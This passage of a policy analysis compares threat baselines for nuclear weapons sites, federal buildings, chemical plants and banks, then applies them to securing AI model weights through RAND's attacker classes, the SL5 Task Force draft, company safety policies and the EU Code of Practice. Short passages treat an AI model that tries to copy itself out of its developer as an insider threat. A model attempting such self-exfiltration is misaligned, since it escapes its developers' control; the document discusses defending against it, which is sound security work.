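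Cleared employees would know which switches to replace but might not be allowed to tell the purchasing department why. The foreign service might also notice if all four companies suddenly stopped buying one brand. The intelligence agency would have to decide whether protecting the informant was worth leaving the switches in place for a few more months, and the companies would bear much of the risk.

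Foreign employees would need access to the protected description, because some of them are engineers who design the defences. Mitch and colleagues point out that the ordinary clearance process requires American citizenship. A category like Safeguards Information would be more practical, since it relies on background checks instead of clearances.

But the FBI's records may contain little about someone who grew up abroad, and a criminal records check is unlikely to reveal a secret relationship with a foreign intelligence service. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government could check specifically for such relationships without granting a clearance. The checks could cover foreign nationals, although the agency doing them would need new legal powers. Most employees would never need the threat description, because a researcher can follow a rule that two people must approve every copy of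 the weights without knowing which attacker it is meant to stop.

Each company would still need several people with clearances. If its only cleared employee is on holiday when an urgent warning arrives, nobody else can read it. At least one of the cleared employees should be an executive who can approve spending, because a security engineer who is not allowed to explain the threat may struggle to get money to defend against it.

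With only four companies, briefings would be easy to organise, but anonymity would be almost impossible. If the lead agency reports an attack on "a developer" that had just finished training a large model, the other three can probably guess which one. A company may then hesitate to report an intrusion that could embarrass it in front of competitors. The agency could reduce this problem by letting the affected company check the wording before anyone else sees it, as long as this did not delay urgent warnings.

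A yearly review like the NRC's may be too slow for computer attacks. Rosen and Covino propose a list of warning signs that AI systems are approaching dangerous capabilities, with agreed responses to each. Their proposal is aimed at export controls and spending on defence, but the regulator could use similar signs to trigger an early review of the DBT. For example, if foreign hackers obtained a model that could find unknown flaws in common software, the regulator would review the DBT without waiting for the next annual report.

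The regulator would also need critics who can read the protected documents and don't work for the four companies. Rosen and Covino want the government to keep a reserve of cleared outside experts for AI emergencies. Some of these experts could review the draft DBT alongside the companies and write a classified opinion on whether it is strong enough. After each review, the regulator could publish whether the attackers in the description had become stronger or weaker, and whether the experts agreed with the change. This would reveal very little to a foreign intelligence service, but the public could see if the regulator weakened the description several times in a row against the experts' advice.

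## Government threat baselines outside nuclear power

The NRC limits its DBT to attackers whom a private guard force can reasonably be expected to stop. The American government also writes threat descriptions for its own nuclear weapons sites and office buildings, where it pays for the defence itself. It regulated private chemical plants for 16 years without giving them a comparable description. Financial regulators in Britain and the EU instead have banks undergo tests based on what particular groups of hackers are doing at the time.

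### Nuclear weapons sites

The Department of Energy (DOE) owns the laboratories and factories that design, build and dismantle American nuclear weapons. Contractors run the sites and provide the guards at government expense. These guards have automatic weapons, night vision equipment and body armour, so DOE can assume stronger attackers than the NRC does. The official figures are secret, but in slides for a 2013 conference, Kirkham and Kuperman put the number of outside attackers at about 20 in DOE's threat description and five or six in the NRC's. According to the slides, DOE also included rocket-propelled grenades and heavy sniper rifles, which the NRC did not.

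DOE traditionally bases its DBT on the Postulated Threat, a classified assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency and the security offices of several other agencies. After the September 11 attacks, DOE officials realised that their 1999 DBT was obsolete, but they took 21 months to replace it. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2004) explains that the intelligence agencies finished the new Postulated Threat nine months late, partly because they disagreed about how many attackers to expect and what stopping them would cost. DOE then had the same argument internally while it sent successive drafts to its offices and contractors for comment.

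Until May 2003, the sites officially had to defeat only the attackers described in the 1999 design basis threat. They also took nearly 30 extra precautions, such as searching more vehicles and putting more guards on duty. The precautions cost each site between $18,000 and almost $200,000 a week, mostly in overtime. Guards were tired from the overtime, trained less, and took part in fewer mock attacks. Most sites never used their usual computer models or full-scale exercises to test whether the precautions would help against a larger group of attackers.

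The 2003 DBT specified more attackers than the 1999 version, but in most cases fewer than the Postulated Threat. Sites that handled complete nuclear weapons had to prepare for a force near the lower end of the intelligence agencies' range. Other sites with weapons-usable plutonium or uranium had to prepare for about as many attackers as in the early 1980s.

DOE's security office argued that the intelligence agencies had described the worst case anywhere in the world over ten years, while the office was planning for American sites over five. The distinction is reasonable, although the agencies had stopped distinguishing between foreign and domestic threats after September 11. The office also believed that the Postulated Threat covered only complete weapons, but the document explicitly included the material for making them. Officials at all levels told GAO that concern about money had played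 a large role. Some called the resulting design basis threat the "funding basis threat", meaning the largest threat the department could afford to defend against.

The smaller number of attackers was hardest to justify at sites where intruders might be able to assemble a crude nuclear device on the spot. DOE's independent inspectors thought these sites should prepare for the same attackers as a weapons site, because the worst outcome at both was a nuclear explosion. Public ownership had removed the limit on what weapons guards could carry, but DOE still faced pressure to assume a threat that fitted the budget.

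### A target that kept moving

DOE gave its sites until the end of fiscal year 2006 to meet the 2003 DBT. Some sites estimated that they would need up to five years, even with enough money. DOE had no official estimate of the total cost when GAO reported. It had asked for $134 million for the first year of upgrades, but its officials considered the figures behind that request poor because most sites had not yet worked out what they needed.

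The department then changed the DBT again before the sites could comply:

- In October 2004, it assumed a larger terrorist force and set a deadline of October 2008, as GAO told Congress in 2005. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2005) called for prompt, coordinated action to meet the new requirements at the five sites run by DOE's energy and science office.
- In 2005, it weakened the description. The journalist George Lobsenz reported that some people mocked this version as the "dollar-based threat", and that the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, said it had cut the assumed force by 25% at most sites.
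- In August 2008, two months before the 2004 deadline, it replaced the DBT with a "Graded Security Protection" policy. According to POGO's *In the Midst of Nuclear Weapons Site Security Test Failures* (2008), some sites' requirements would fall.

GAO found in 2010 that most sites had stopped working towards the 2005 version once the new policy came out. Kirkham and Kuperman wrote in 2013 that the policy had no deadline and that, while sites planned for it, they still had to defend only against the attackers described in the 2003 DBT.

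New intelligence probably justified some revisions to the DBT, but a site that expects another revision next year has good reason to put off building a wall. Moving the material elsewhere is less exposed to revisions, because the emptied building needs no guards even if the DBT changes again. DOE planned to close some facilities and concentrate their plutonium and uranium at other sites. POGO and Congress pressed it to reduce the number of sites further.

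The name "design basis threat" returned with the Department of Energy's classified *Design Basis Threat (DBT) Order* (2016). By the time of the department's *Design Basis Threat (DBT)* (2024), there was also a version for people allowed to read sensitive unclassified information.

A DBT can also discourage contractors from preparing for threats it omits. An investigation by DOE's inspector general found that security contractors generally trained and tested their guards against drones only if DOE had identified drones as a means of attack, Oak Ridge Today reported. The contractors were following their instructions, but anyone could buy a drone while DOE was still updating its order.

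DOE no longer uses a single threat description for all its sites. The Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Planning* (2024) required every part of the department to use the DBT when analysing the security of its most important assets. The Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), approved on August 5, keeps the DBT as the starting point for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons. Other parts must develop their own threat descriptions, including the attackers' numbers, equipment and tactics, from threat results that a designated federal official has approved.

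In *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (Department of Energy, 2026), Energy Secretary Chris Wright presented this and other changes as removing unnecessary barriers to scientists' work. A physics laboratory with no weapons-grade material may well not need guards able to fight off a terrorist team. But a local threat description is also easier to fit to a local budget, and someone has to check it. *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026) reported GAO's finding that staff cuts had already weakened the government's supervision.

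The 2026 order still requires contractors to analyse how well their defences would work, but allows only a federal official to accept the remaining risk. This is a useful safeguard because a contractor that cannot stop the assumed attackers can't decide for itself that the danger is tolerable.

### Federal office buildings

The US government set up the Interagency Security Committee in October 1995, six months after a truck bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City. Security Magazine reported that the committee brought together 45 agencies and covered more than 300,000 civilian facilities. These range from small local offices to department headquarters, so it would make little sense to assume the same number of attackers for all of them.

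The committee's DBT is organised around "undesirable events", which American Security Today describes as incidents directed at a building that harm its operation, its agency's mission or its staff. Examples include a vehicle bomb and an armed attack in the lobby. For each event, the DBT gives a baseline scenario that planners can use to judge whether a building's defences are adequate. It also profiles the types of adversary, how they are organised and what they can do, according to the Interagency Security Committee (2021). The DBT is restricted to official use.

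A second restricted document lists countermeasures for the events. Planners give each building one of five security levels, based on factors such as its size, the number of people in it and its symbolic importance. The level determines the baseline measures, which planners then adjust to the building's own risks. A tax office and a courthouse can therefore start from the same vehicle bomb scenario but end up with different barriers. The Interagency Security Committee's *The Risk Management Process for Federal Facilities* (2024) limits the use of the standard baseline, so the assessment of each building carries more weight.

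This method combines a threat description with a list of measures, so a building manager doesn't need to work out how long a door would delay an intruder. The agencies that occupy a building pay for its security. Their representatives decide together whether to buy a recommended measure or accept the risk, so the agencies that would save money by declining a measure also judge whether they need it.

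The committee updates its DBT much more regularly than DOE did in the 2000s. One of its subcommittees works on annual updates, according to CISA, the federal agency for cyber and infrastructure security. CISA's *Additional Interagency Security Committee Resources* lists old editions from September 2014, January 2016, June 2017 and July 2018, which are 13 to 17 months apart. This frequency fits the IAEA's advice for nuclear sites. CISA's *Interagency Security Committee Policies, Standards, Best Practices, Guidance Documents, and White Papers* lists a 2023 edition as part of the 2024 standard.

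Federal buildings do not have to undergo anything like the NRC's mock attacks, so even a current threat description may have little effect on security at their entrances. In 2024, GAO investigators made 27 attempts to carry prohibited items such as pepper spray and batons into 14 federal buildings, and guards missed the items about half the time. An assessment of the buildings' countermeasures would have confirmed that they had guards and screening equipment, even though the guards often failed to detect prohibited items.

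### Chemical plants

DOE's 2003 DBT required nuclear weapons sites to protect their dangerous chemicals to "industry standards". GAO pointed out that no such standards existed, because no federal law explicitly required chemical plants to assess their weaknesses or defend themselves against terrorists. Congress filled this gap in 2006 by authorising the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which the Department of Homeland Security put into effect in 2007.

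Companies had to report holding more than a set amount of any of about 300 chemicals. The department placed the most dangerous sites in four tiers, and the companies running them had to assess each site's vulnerabilities and submit a security plan. The plan had to meet 18 performance standards on subjects such as the perimeter, theft, sabotage, background checks and computer security. Companies paid for their own security measures, and government inspectors checked whether each site matched its plan.

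CFATS gave companies even more freedom than the NRC does. By law, the department could not reject a plan just because it lacked a particular measure, such as a fence. The regulation also did not specify an attacker that a company's measures together had to defeat. It required each company's assessment to cover threats from insiders, outsiders, and outsiders with inside help, without specifying the number of attackers or their weapons. The department's guidance set stricter goals for higher tiers, but whether a site met a goal such as a "high likelihood" of detecting intruders depended on who the intruders were.

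Inspectors needed a long time to judge thousands of different plans. In 2013, GAO estimated that the department might need another seven to nine years to review its backlog of roughly 3,100 plans. The department later sped up its reviews and finished sooner. Because there are only a handful of AI developers, a regulator would have far fewer plans to review, though each would be more complicated.

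The department's guidance on computer security became outdated. The department published it in 2009, a year before researchers discovered Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant by taking over industrial controllers similar to those used in chemical plants. GAO found in 2020 that the department had still not updated the guidance. A performance standard becomes obsolete more slowly than a list of approved software, but companies and inspectors relied on the guidance to decide what the standard meant.

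CFATS also depended on companies to identify themselves. In April 2013, a fertiliser depot in the town of West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. The owner had never reported its ammonium nitrate to the department, which therefore had not assessed the site. The rule worked better as an incentive to hold less, because a company that got rid of enough of a chemical could leave the programme. By the government's count, more than 3,000 sites left after reducing, removing or changing their stocks.

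Congress had only ever authorised the programme temporarily. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend it in July 2023, but the Senate did not pass the bill before the programme's legal authority lapsed on July 28. After that, the government could not use the programme to enforce the security plans, inspect the sites or check employees' names against its list of suspected terrorists.

### Banks

The Bank of England introduced CBEST, its scheme for testing the cyber security of important financial companies, in 2014. A company pays one approved firm to gather intelligence on who is likely to attack it and how, and another to imitate those attackers. The regulators oversee the work.

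For example, the intelligence firm might choose Lazarus, a North Korean group that the American government blames for stealing $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016. The firm would study how the group deceives employees and moves through a network, then search for information the group could use against the bank being tested, such as the names of staff who handle payments. The testers would use this research to plan an attack, then try to reach the bank's payment system using the group's methods. Only a few people at the bank would know about the test.

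The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU (threat intelligence-based ethical red teaming), in 2018. A red team is a group of mock attackers. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial companies selected by the authorities to undergo a threat-led test of their live systems at least every three years, though the authorities can change the interval. The mock attack lasts at least 12 weeks.

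DORA addresses tester independence and shared suppliers, two problems that also arise in other tests. Some companies may use their own staff as testers, but they must hire outsiders for every third test, and the largest banks must always use outsiders. The threat intelligence must always come from outside the company. At nuclear plants, by contrast, the industry supplies the mock attackers. DORA also requires companies to secure the participation of the suppliers they depend on. Several banks can test a shared supplier together, so a cloud company doesn't have to let a different team attack the same systems for every customer.

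Unlike the NRC's rules, the tests make no exception for foreign states. If a state's hackers are a realistic threat, the testers can imitate them. The tests have no pass mark, so the bank doesn't have to defeat the testers, but it must correct the weaknesses they find under the authorities' supervision. This makes it easier to choose a demanding scenario, because nobody has to decide beforehand whether a private company can reasonably be expected to defeat the attackers.

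Because the tests have no pass mark, it is also hard to tell how secure banks have become. The Bank of England publishes summaries of its findings without naming companies, and these describe many basic weaknesses, such as unpatched software and poorly protected passwords. The findings are useful to other banks, but when a tester gets in with a weak password, the test shows little about whether the bank could stop a more sophisticated attack.

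Tests based on intelligence about current attackers can also miss new methods. If every known group begins with deceptive emails, the testers may spend their 12 weeks on emails while a new group prepares to bribe a supplier. TIBER-EU partly addresses this by allowing a scenario based on methods attackers might use in the future.

### Which features would suit AI developers

The table compares the four systems.

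| Sites | Who describes the attacker | How specific | Who pays | How tested | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons sites | DOE, starting from an intelligence assessment | Numbers, weapons and tactics; secret | Government | Mock attacks and computer models | Revisions overtook the sites' upgrades |
| Federal buildings | A committee of agencies | A scenario for each event; restricted | Agencies in the building | Risk assessments and some covert tests | Regular updates, but guards missed forbidden items |
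| Chemical plants | Mostly the company | General types of threat | Company | Inspections | Old cyber guidance; authority lapsed in 2023 |
| Banks | An intelligence firm, under regulators' supervision | Particular groups and their methods | Bank | Long attacks on live systems | Tests still find basic weaknesses |

The banks' method is the best starting point for a few rich AI companies. They can afford the tests, face some of the same state hackers as banks, and also depend on outside cloud suppliers. A new scenario for each test would also reflect attackers' current methods better than guidance that stays the same for a decade. But three years is too long between tests of companies that change so quickly. A developer could instead be tested every year, and again before it stores a much more capable model.

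Banks have many real thefts to learn from, but AI developers have few or no known thefts of model weights to study. An intelligence firm would therefore have to infer attackers' methods from past espionage against other industries. The government should set a minimum threat that every test has to include, even if the firm finds no group that has attacked an AI company that way. The tests would also need a pass mark, because a developer can't undo the theft of a model the way a bank can often trace or reverse a fraudulent payment.

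DOE's experience supports the IAEA's practice of keeping the threat assessment separate from the DBT, because the separation let GAO identify the gap between them. If an assessment describes a foreign operation with 1,000 people but the regulator requires developers to stop only one with 50, a named official should have to accept the remaining risk or assign another agency to deal with it. The regulator should also revise the physical and digital parts of the DBT on different schedules. A developer can change its access rules within days, but if the required thickness of a data centre's walls changes every year, the developer may never finish building them.

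Standard packages like those for federal buildings matter less when the regulator has only a few companies to study, but a fixed date for the next review would still be useful. The regulator could follow CFATS in rewarding developers for having less to protect, for example by relaxing the rules for a computing centre that no longer stores any weights. The lapse of CFATS also shows the danger of putting an expiry date on the whole programme. Congress could make the threat description for AI developers expire every year, to force the regulator to update it, but make the power to inspect developers permanent.

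## RAND's attacker classes and the companies' own security commitments

A government writing a threat description for AI developers could borrow from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which sorts possible thieves into five classes and sets out what protection each would call for. Some AI companies now refer to this work when they explain their security policies, but each company still decides for itself which attackers it will try to stop.

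### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls the classes operational capacities and numbers them OC1 to OC5. Each describes a single operation by its people, time, money and existing advantages. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reprint the definitions in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report:

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Existing advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
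| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | One capable hacker | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking tools |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure; for an insider, access to the company |
| OC4 | 100 people, including spies and specialists in break-ins | A year | $10 million | A state's legal cover and ability to intercept communications |
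| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | A state's infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The last column matters because a budget alone would understate a state's strength. An attacker might have to pay $500,000 for a way to take over the Chrome browser, in RAND's example, but an intelligence agency that already has one can reuse it at little extra cost.

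Because the classes describe operations, one intelligence service can run operations in two of them. The leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they run OC5 operations against only a handful of targets. A developer's worst realistic attacker therefore depends on how badly a foreign government wants its model, which the developer can't observe.

### From attackers to security levels

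RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to match the five attacker classes. To decide what each level should include, its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. They kept a method on the list if they found a real case of its use, or if enough experts considered it likely or knew of secret cases.

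The experts then helped score how feasible each method was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming an ordinary technology company with basic security. A defence against a method generally became a requirement at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1. If reading a computer's electromagnetic signals from outside the building scored 1 for the first three classes, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, for instance, shielding against it would become a requirement at SL4. The researchers adjusted the lists of requirements in further rounds of consultation, in some cases adding backup defences in case one failed.

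Each level includes everything in the levels below it:

| Level | What it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic professionals | Weights stored only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Software that makes the weights hard to copy even for authorised staff, two independent layers of defence |
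| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, chips that protect the weights during use, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights not in commercial use, eight layers |

The feasibility scores are for a single operation, so a company that faces many attempts is in more danger than a single score indicates. If 20 groups independently tried an attack with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 64%.

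RAND's claims also become more cautious at higher levels. It says that an SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about whether a company had to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most. The top two levels are therefore informed guesses, and no public data exists that could settle the disagreement.

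### How long SL5 would take

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible". It expected developers to need about a year for most of its urgent recommendations, such as storing the weights in fewer places and giving fewer people access. The measures against the most capable attackers might take around five years, so a company that started immediately would finish around 2029.

Part of the delay is due to research that still has to be done. A model in commercial use has to answer questions from the internet, and RAND knew of no standard product that could protect such a system from a determined state. It proposed a new kind of device that would hold the weights and release only the model's answers, similar to the tamper-resistant modules banks use to work with encryption keys without revealing them. Developers would also need isolated networks for training and research, and RAND thought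 they would probably need help from national security agencies. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national programme to reach that level.

### How the scheme compares with a DBT

RAND and the IAEA both start by describing an attacker and then work out what defences are needed. RAND gives budgets and staff numbers for its attackers, which makes its descriptions even more specific than the computer section of the IAEA's form. But RAND says its security levels are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, so a company that protects a model only against OC2 attackers breaks no rule, even if a foreign state is trying to steal the model.

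Unlike a DBT, the scale also sets no point beyond which the state is responsible for defense. When a developer stops at SL3, nobody becomes responsible for defending against OC4 attackers. RAND's advice to seek government help doesn't oblige any agency to give it.

RAND also doesn't offer an official test of whether a developer meets a security level. From SL3 upwards, it recommends mock attacks by an elite outside team with access to the system's design and code, but these are only one of the listed measures and have no pass mark. A developer could adopt every SL3 measure and still have its weights stolen by ten skilled criminals. RAND warns that judging whether a real system meets a given level is difficult and even controversial.

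RAND's treatment of OC3 also conflicts with the IAEA's rule against combining the worst attributes of different groups. OC3 contains both criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, and its score for each method of attack reflects whichever of them is best at it. SL3 therefore includes defences against both. A company that worries only about outsiders may spend more than it needs to as a result. But a gang can bribe an employee, and the IAEA wants operators to plan for such cooperation too.

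RAND also describes an attacker, as a performance-based rule does, and lists security measures, as a prescriptive rule does. Security teams may adapt the list. The combination suits companies that have never planned against a foreign intelligence service, though a hurried team may focus on completing the list and forget the attacker.

### Levels for ideas

The 2024 scheme covers only the theft of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended it to algorithmic insights, the know-how behind better models. They held a workshop with 20 experts in 2025 and identified 44 ways to steal an insight, six of them new. Their five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the same five classes of attacker.

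A thief can use a stolen model immediately, but can use a stolen training method to improve every model they build afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Benefiting from a stolen method requires computers, data and engineers, so these methods are most valuable to large companies and states, or to someone who can sell to them.

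Many defences for weights, such as a slow outgoing connection, don't work for ideas. Workshop participants pointed out that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak in a conversation at a party. The main defence is instead to divide the knowledge, so that no employee can give away all of it:

- At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it.
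- At ISL3, the company sets up formal compartments with lists of authorised people.
- At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, and employees face strict rules on travel and publications.
- At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and some staff may have to live on site.

These restrictions would slow research, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects. The experts mostly accepted that the highest security levels would be necessary against states and very costly, but disagreed about whether they were worth the cost. Experts from traditional cyber security doubted the value of measures such as soundproof rooms, which those from the intelligence world mostly considered essential.

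The attacker's strength is a less useful guide for protecting insights than for protecting weights. The experts thought even an OC1 amateur could exploit a careless former employee or an exposed password. A threat description for insights would therefore have to focus more on how employees might leak information than on the attacker's budget. Companies can choose different levels for different assets, for example SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights.

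### A draft standard for the highest level

The SL5 Task Force, a project of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, is trying to turn RAND's highest security level into something a company could build. The group started in March 2025. It had about 40 members that May, according to a talk by its co-leader, Thiergart (2025), in *Security*. By March 2026, when it published its draft standard, its technical track alone had 100 members.

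The Task Force wants American developers to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to do so, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. It doesn't ask them to adopt SL5 now. Like the IAEA's raised threat levels, the switch must be prepared in advance. Nobody can put up a shielded building or redesign a chip in six months, so the draft concentrates on the slowest items, with the aim of having them ready by 2028 or 2029.

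Thiergart and colleagues take their attacker from RAND's OC5 class, but their draft goes beyond RAND's work by also covering research, training data and the sabotage of models. It treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider, although this first version has no measures specifically for that threat.

The weights would stay in "enclaves", small networks that run only approved code. Each enclave would have to fit in a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data could leave. Employees would carry larger files to other sites on encrypted disks. These restrictions could make it impossible to train one model across several data centres, which Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question. Chips are another obstacle, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for some of their protection and commercial manufacturers don't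 claim that their chips can withstand physical attacks.

The draft differs most from nuclear practice in having a company's own chief security officer or site manager, rather than a regulator, certify that a building meets the standard. Security staff from AI companies also helped shape the draft. They know what is feasible, but they work for the companies that would have to pay, much like the operators who commented on the NRC's threat description. A regulator could replace this self-certification without rewriting the draft, because Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an addition to NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that the American government already uses.

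### What the companies promise

After an international summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published policies for managing catastrophic risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the security of model weights among the elements these policies share. Most of the policies follow an "if-then" pattern, in which the company has to add certain protections if a model can do something dangerous.

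The policies often describe who might misuse a model, which is different from describing who might steal it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, collected the descriptions that twelve companies were using in April 2026 for misuse involving weapons of mass destruction or hacking. Magic, a small developer, was unusually specific, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. OpenAI wrote of "novice" actors and "professional hackers", Meta of "a well-resourced group of high-skilled actors", and Microsoft of low-skilled, medium-skilled and expert actors. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia did not describe any particular type of actor.

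Zhang points out that a term like "well-resourced" means little unless the company says how many people or how much money the attacker has. RAND's classes would supply those numbers. If two companies both promised to stop "well-resourced" thieves, one might be preparing for OC3 and the other for OC5, which has a budget 1,000 times larger.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's classes in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.0, from September 2025. The company argues that the people a model would most help to build biological or similar weapons have low to medium resources, and are therefore unlikely to be a serious threat to the weights "at the level of RAND OC3 groups". This reasoning resembles the IAEA's screening of groups by motive and capability, and it supports a lower level of protection against theft. But it assumes that whoever steals the weights will also be the one to use them. A skilled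 criminal group could steal the weights and then sell or publish them.

Anthropic's earlier policy described the attacker more directly. At the third of its AI Safety Levels, ASL-3, the policy required a model to be "highly protected against non-state attackers attempting to steal model weights". Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company first applied this standard to Claude Opus 4. The standard excluded some insiders and about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state, so its attacker was close to OC3 but somewhat weaker.

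In the same policy, Anthropic promised to pause developing and deploying its models if it could not put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level. Anthropic changed this on February 24, 2026, with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains the company's main reason, which is that catastrophic risk depends on every leading developer, so if Anthropic slowed down alone, less responsible companies could take the lead.

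Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the highest security requirements alone. According to *responsible scaling policy v3*, an unofficial summary of the announcement, Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that strong protection against states was "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies. This is an honest use of RAND's finding. A nuclear operator could say much the same about an attack by a foreign army, but it can point to a government with the main responsibility for defending against one, while Anthropic could only recommend what the industry as a whole should do.

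Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, 2026, is stricter about explaining risks than about pausing. It keeps the separate recommendations and has detailed sections on public risk reports and their review by outsiders. A reviewer can say that the defences are too weak for the likely attacker, but such a finding does not commit Anthropic to pause until they are stronger.

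### What outside reviewers found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

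The scores cover risk management in general, not just security, and they involve judgement. They are also based on what companies wrote, so a company with excellent defences and a vague policy would score badly. The details are more useful than the totals for understanding who chooses the attacker. Stelling and colleagues found that most policies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors, who would tell the board when the company was not following its policy.

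Some commitments had also become weaker without a clear explanation. Stelling and colleagues note that without one, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat. If a company drops a measure because a better one has replaced it, publishing that reason takes very little effort.

### Can companies be trusted to choose their own attacker?

A company that decides which attackers to defend against can choose ones it already knows how to stop. It can also change that decision if the defences prove expensive or a competitor releases a better model. Stelling and colleagues found several policies that measured risk relative to competitors. This could lower standards across the industry, because if each company promises only to add little to the danger that others already pose, one careless developer allows all the others to relax their safeguards.

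Defenders of voluntary commitments can reply that governments also weaken their requirements. Department of Energy officials joked about a "funding basis threat", and the NRC can weaken its secret annexes without the public finding out. A company's policy is at least public, so anyone can compare the new version with the old one. Companies can also act faster. Anthropic went from version 3.0 of its policy to version 3.4 in less than five months, whereas the NRC needed almost four years to write its 2003 orders into a regulation.

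Companies can change their commitments quickly, which is an advantage when attackers' abilities change every few months, but it also lets them drop a promise as quickly as they made it. Publishing the commitments helps only if the wording is specific enough to compare. Readers can see that a promise to pause has disappeared, but they can't tell whether "well-resourced" means a weaker attacker this year than last year. They also can't check the defences themselves, which are secret. A nuclear plant's defences are secret too, but an inspector is allowed to examine them.

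The objection is therefore stronger than the reply, and Anthropic's own reasoning supports the objection. If a developer can't afford strong security while its competitors go without, a voluntary commitment will tend to fail just when it becomes expensive. If a regulator instead set the minimum attacker that developers must defend against, the requirement would apply to every developer in the country, so none would fall behind the others by meeting it. It would not bind foreign competitors, which is a serious limit. Companies could still promise more than the minimum and revise those additional promises as often as they liked.

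Until a regulator sets such a minimum, companies could make their promises easier to check by naming an OC class for each model and publishing the reason whenever they choose a weaker class. This would cost little and reveal less than the SL5 draft already does. It would also show which attackers no company had promised to stop, so a government could decide whether to deal with those attackers itself.

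## Laws and proposals that set requirements for AI developers

No published rule in the EU or the United States specifies the attacker an AI developer must be able to defeat. Several laws and proposals require developers to protect their models, but they differ in whether they describe the attacker, who writes the description, who checks the defences, and what happens to a company that does not meet the requirements.

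### The EU's security goal

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "adequate" cyber security for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers them one way to comply. Each company that signs it must set a "Security Goal". ASIS International, an association of security professionals, explains that this means specifying the attackers the company's measures are meant to stop.

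The goal has to cover insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. A company must therefore include foreign intelligence services if it expects them to attack, but it decides which attackers to expect and how much skill and money to assume they have. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the appropriate security measures, such as protecting unreleased weights and blocking unauthorised network access, depend on the goal.

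This follows the IAEA's method, except that the company takes the state's role. The Code also does not give companies a threat assessment to start from. Intelligence agencies and the police help to write that assessment in the IAEA's method, whereas the Code's drafters described themselves, in a statement republished by the Future of Life Institute, as independent AI experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking.

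Some measures are more specific. According to ASIS International, the Code has four requirements for insider threats:

- background checks on people who can read or change unreleased weights, or who might reasonably get that access
- training in how to recognise and report insider threats
- isolated environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself out
- checks of the training data for signs of tampering

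The third item treats the model as a possible insider, as the draft SL5 standard does.

The European Commission's AI Office supervises the companies. Under the Commission's Code, each company must send the office an unredacted copy of its safety and security framework within five business days of confirming it. The company must reassess the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if its security measures have become much less effective. Each update needs a changelog explaining what changed and why, which would prevent the unexplained retreats that Stelling and colleagues found in voluntary policies. Companies must also commission regular outside reviews of their security.

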